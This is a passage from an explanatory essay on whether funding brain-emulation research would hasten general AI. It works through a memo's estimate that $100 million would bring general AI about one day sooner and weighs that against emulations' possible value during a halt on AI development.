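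Another proposal is to improve scanning but not neuron models. Emulation needs both, but better neuron models might help people build brain-inspired AI, while better scans probably wouldn't. In a 2020 online discussion, a critic expected AI developers to train networks on the expensive scan data, as Gwern had proposed, during the decades before anyone scanned a complete human brain. A defender of the proposal to improve only scanning replied that evolution fitted the brain's wiring to the behaviour of real neurons, so the same wiring might not help artificial ones.

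The critic's main example used recordings of activity in living brains, whereas a connectome maps the wiring in dead tissue. Recordings have already helped train a few networks on narrow tasks. There is less evidence that wiring helps, although Jin and colleagues had some success using a fly's wiring. Mapping dead tissue therefore looks safer than recording activity or studying how neurons learn.

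Funding only brain scans may also do less to bring emulation closer. Salamon thought computational neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck, and finding the rules that neurons follow is still the least predictable part of the work. A funder who paid only for scans could end up with a complete map of a human brain that nobody knew how to turn into a working emulation.

### One day for $100 million

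The 2026 memo estimates the size of the effect. If somebody spent $100 million on emulation before general AI existed, general AI would arrive about one day sooner on average. The calculation multiplies two fractions:

years gained = F₁ × F₂

F₁ is the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience. F₂ is $100 million divided by the amount the world spends each year on neuroscience that could be relevant to AI.

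The date of general AI cancels out of the formula. If general AI is 20 years away instead of 10, the $100 million is half as large a share of all the neuroscience done by then, but neuroscience also contributes to twice as many years of AI progress.

To estimate F₁, the memo lists 20 important advances in deep learning. Neuroscience strongly influenced two of them, the idea of a neural network and convolutional networks. It had a weak connection with five more, including temporal-difference learning and attention, and no meaningful connection with the remaining 13, including backpropagation and transformers. The memo concludes that neuroscience contributed perhaps 20 percent over the field's whole history, on a generous count, but about 5 percent over the past 15 years and almost nothing in the past five.

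Spending also suggests that neuroscience contributes only a small share of AI progress. The world spends $100 billion to $200 billion a year on AI research and development, and relevant neuroscience costs about 2 percent as much. If neuroscience contributed far more than 2 percent of AI progress, AI companies would be making a huge mistake by not paying for more of it. The memo estimates F₁ at 3 percent on average, though it considers zero the most likely value.

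For F₂, it estimates that relevant neuroscience costs $1 billion to $2 billion a year, which makes $100 million about 7 percent. The result is

0.03 × 0.07 = 0.0021 years, or about 0.8 days

With lower and higher values for both fractions, the estimate runs from 0.2 to 4 days.

The spending figure is uncertain, but it can't change the answer much. Zanichelli and colleagues put spending on basic neuroscience at only $0.5 billion a year, which would raise the estimate to about two days. F₁ matters more, because the past is a poor guide to it if AI still needs one big idea from the brain. The memo's highest value for F₁, 10 percent, allows for this. It assumes a 20 percent chance per decade of a discovery that brings general AI forward by five years, which is an average gain of one year per decade. Byrnes, who expects that language models will never become general AI, might put F₁ close to 100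 percent.

The formula also assumes that a dollar spent on emulation is as useful to AI as a dollar spent on other relevant neuroscience. But according to the Effective Altruism Forum essay, ordinary neuroscience will probably produce nothing dangerous soon, while emulators have to reproduce the parts of the brain that make people intelligent. The last column below shows the result if emulation research were ten times as useful to AI, a number chosen only for illustration.

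| Share of AI progress from neuroscience (F₁) | Emulation as useful to AI as other neuroscience | Emulation ten times as useful |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.8 days | 8 days |
| 10% | 2.6 days | 26 days |
| 100% | 26 days | about 8 months |

All these figures are averages, so an average of one day could mean a 1 in 1,800 chance of getting general AI five years sooner, and otherwise no effect.

### Is one day too little to matter?

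The memo calls a day's difference essentially negligible, and for forecasting general AI it is. But a funder has to weigh that day against the benefit of the same $100 million, which the memo also describes as tiny. The memo predicts that emulations will arrive after general AI and cost far more to run, so they would be most useful if governments had agreed to halt AI development and emulations were ready before the agreement collapsed.

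The memo estimates that $100 million spent now would make emulations arrive about 0.3 months sooner after general AI. Let h be the chance per month that the halt collapses, T the number of months needed to build an emulation, and Δ the number of months gained. The chance that the gain makes the difference is about

h × Δ × e^(−hT)

This is largest when h is 1/T. If T is 12 months and Δ is 0.3, it comes to 0.9 percent, and the memo uses 0.3 percent as a more realistic figure. It gives a 1 percent chance that there is such a halt and that emulations are useful during it. It also assumes that having them in time would lower the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. The total benefit is

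0.003 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.000003

or three in a million.

Suppose that every extra year of preparation before general AI lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, a figure invented for illustration. Losing 0.0021 years would then raise the risk by 21 in a million, seven times the benefit. The harm exceeds the benefit whenever a year of preparation lowers the risk by more than about 0.14 percentage points. So the workshop's tie-breaker could still decide the matter for a funder who cares only about this risk. Someone who also values emulation for medicine or basic science would have to count those benefits too.

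### What would make the worry serious again

When the workshop met in 2011, deep learning did not yet dominate AI research, and it was reasonable to think that general AI might come from studying the brain. Since then, AI has advanced mostly through work that doesn't depend on understanding the brain. Funding brain research can bring general AI sooner only if brain research would have produced it first anyway, or if people building AI by other methods use its findings. Emulation probably receives a few tens of millions of dollars a year, thousands of times less than AI research.

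The Center on Long-Term Risk says emulation projects might speed up AI indirectly, by making people more interested in it or by putting pressure on AI groups to move faster. They might also slow AI down by drawing scientists away from it. So few people work on emulation now that any of these effects would be small.

The worry would become serious again if language models stopped improving well short of general AI, because F₁ would then be much higher. It could also become serious if a small piece of emulated cortex learned a useful task from far less data than ordinary networks need. AI companies would then have a good reason to copy it, and they could spend far more on it than its discoverers. A large increase in emulation funding would matter too, since a project that spent $10 billion a year would cost several times as much as all the neuroscience the memo counts as relevant to AI.

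Legal limits on training large models could also revive the worry, because they might slow only the direct route. This is awkward for supporters of emulation because, according to the memo, emulations would be most useful during a halt to AI development. A government that wanted emulations during a halt would have to keep findings about the cortex from people who wanted to use them to build AI.

Emulation research would be less dangerous if someone else had already discovered how the cortex learns. The Effective Altruism Forum essay describes a scenario in which Flourish, the company looking for the brain's core algorithm, finds it but needs time to turn it into a powerful AI. An emulation project would then add little dangerous knowledge, and the essay acknowledges that it could be worth racing to finish an emulation before that AI is built.
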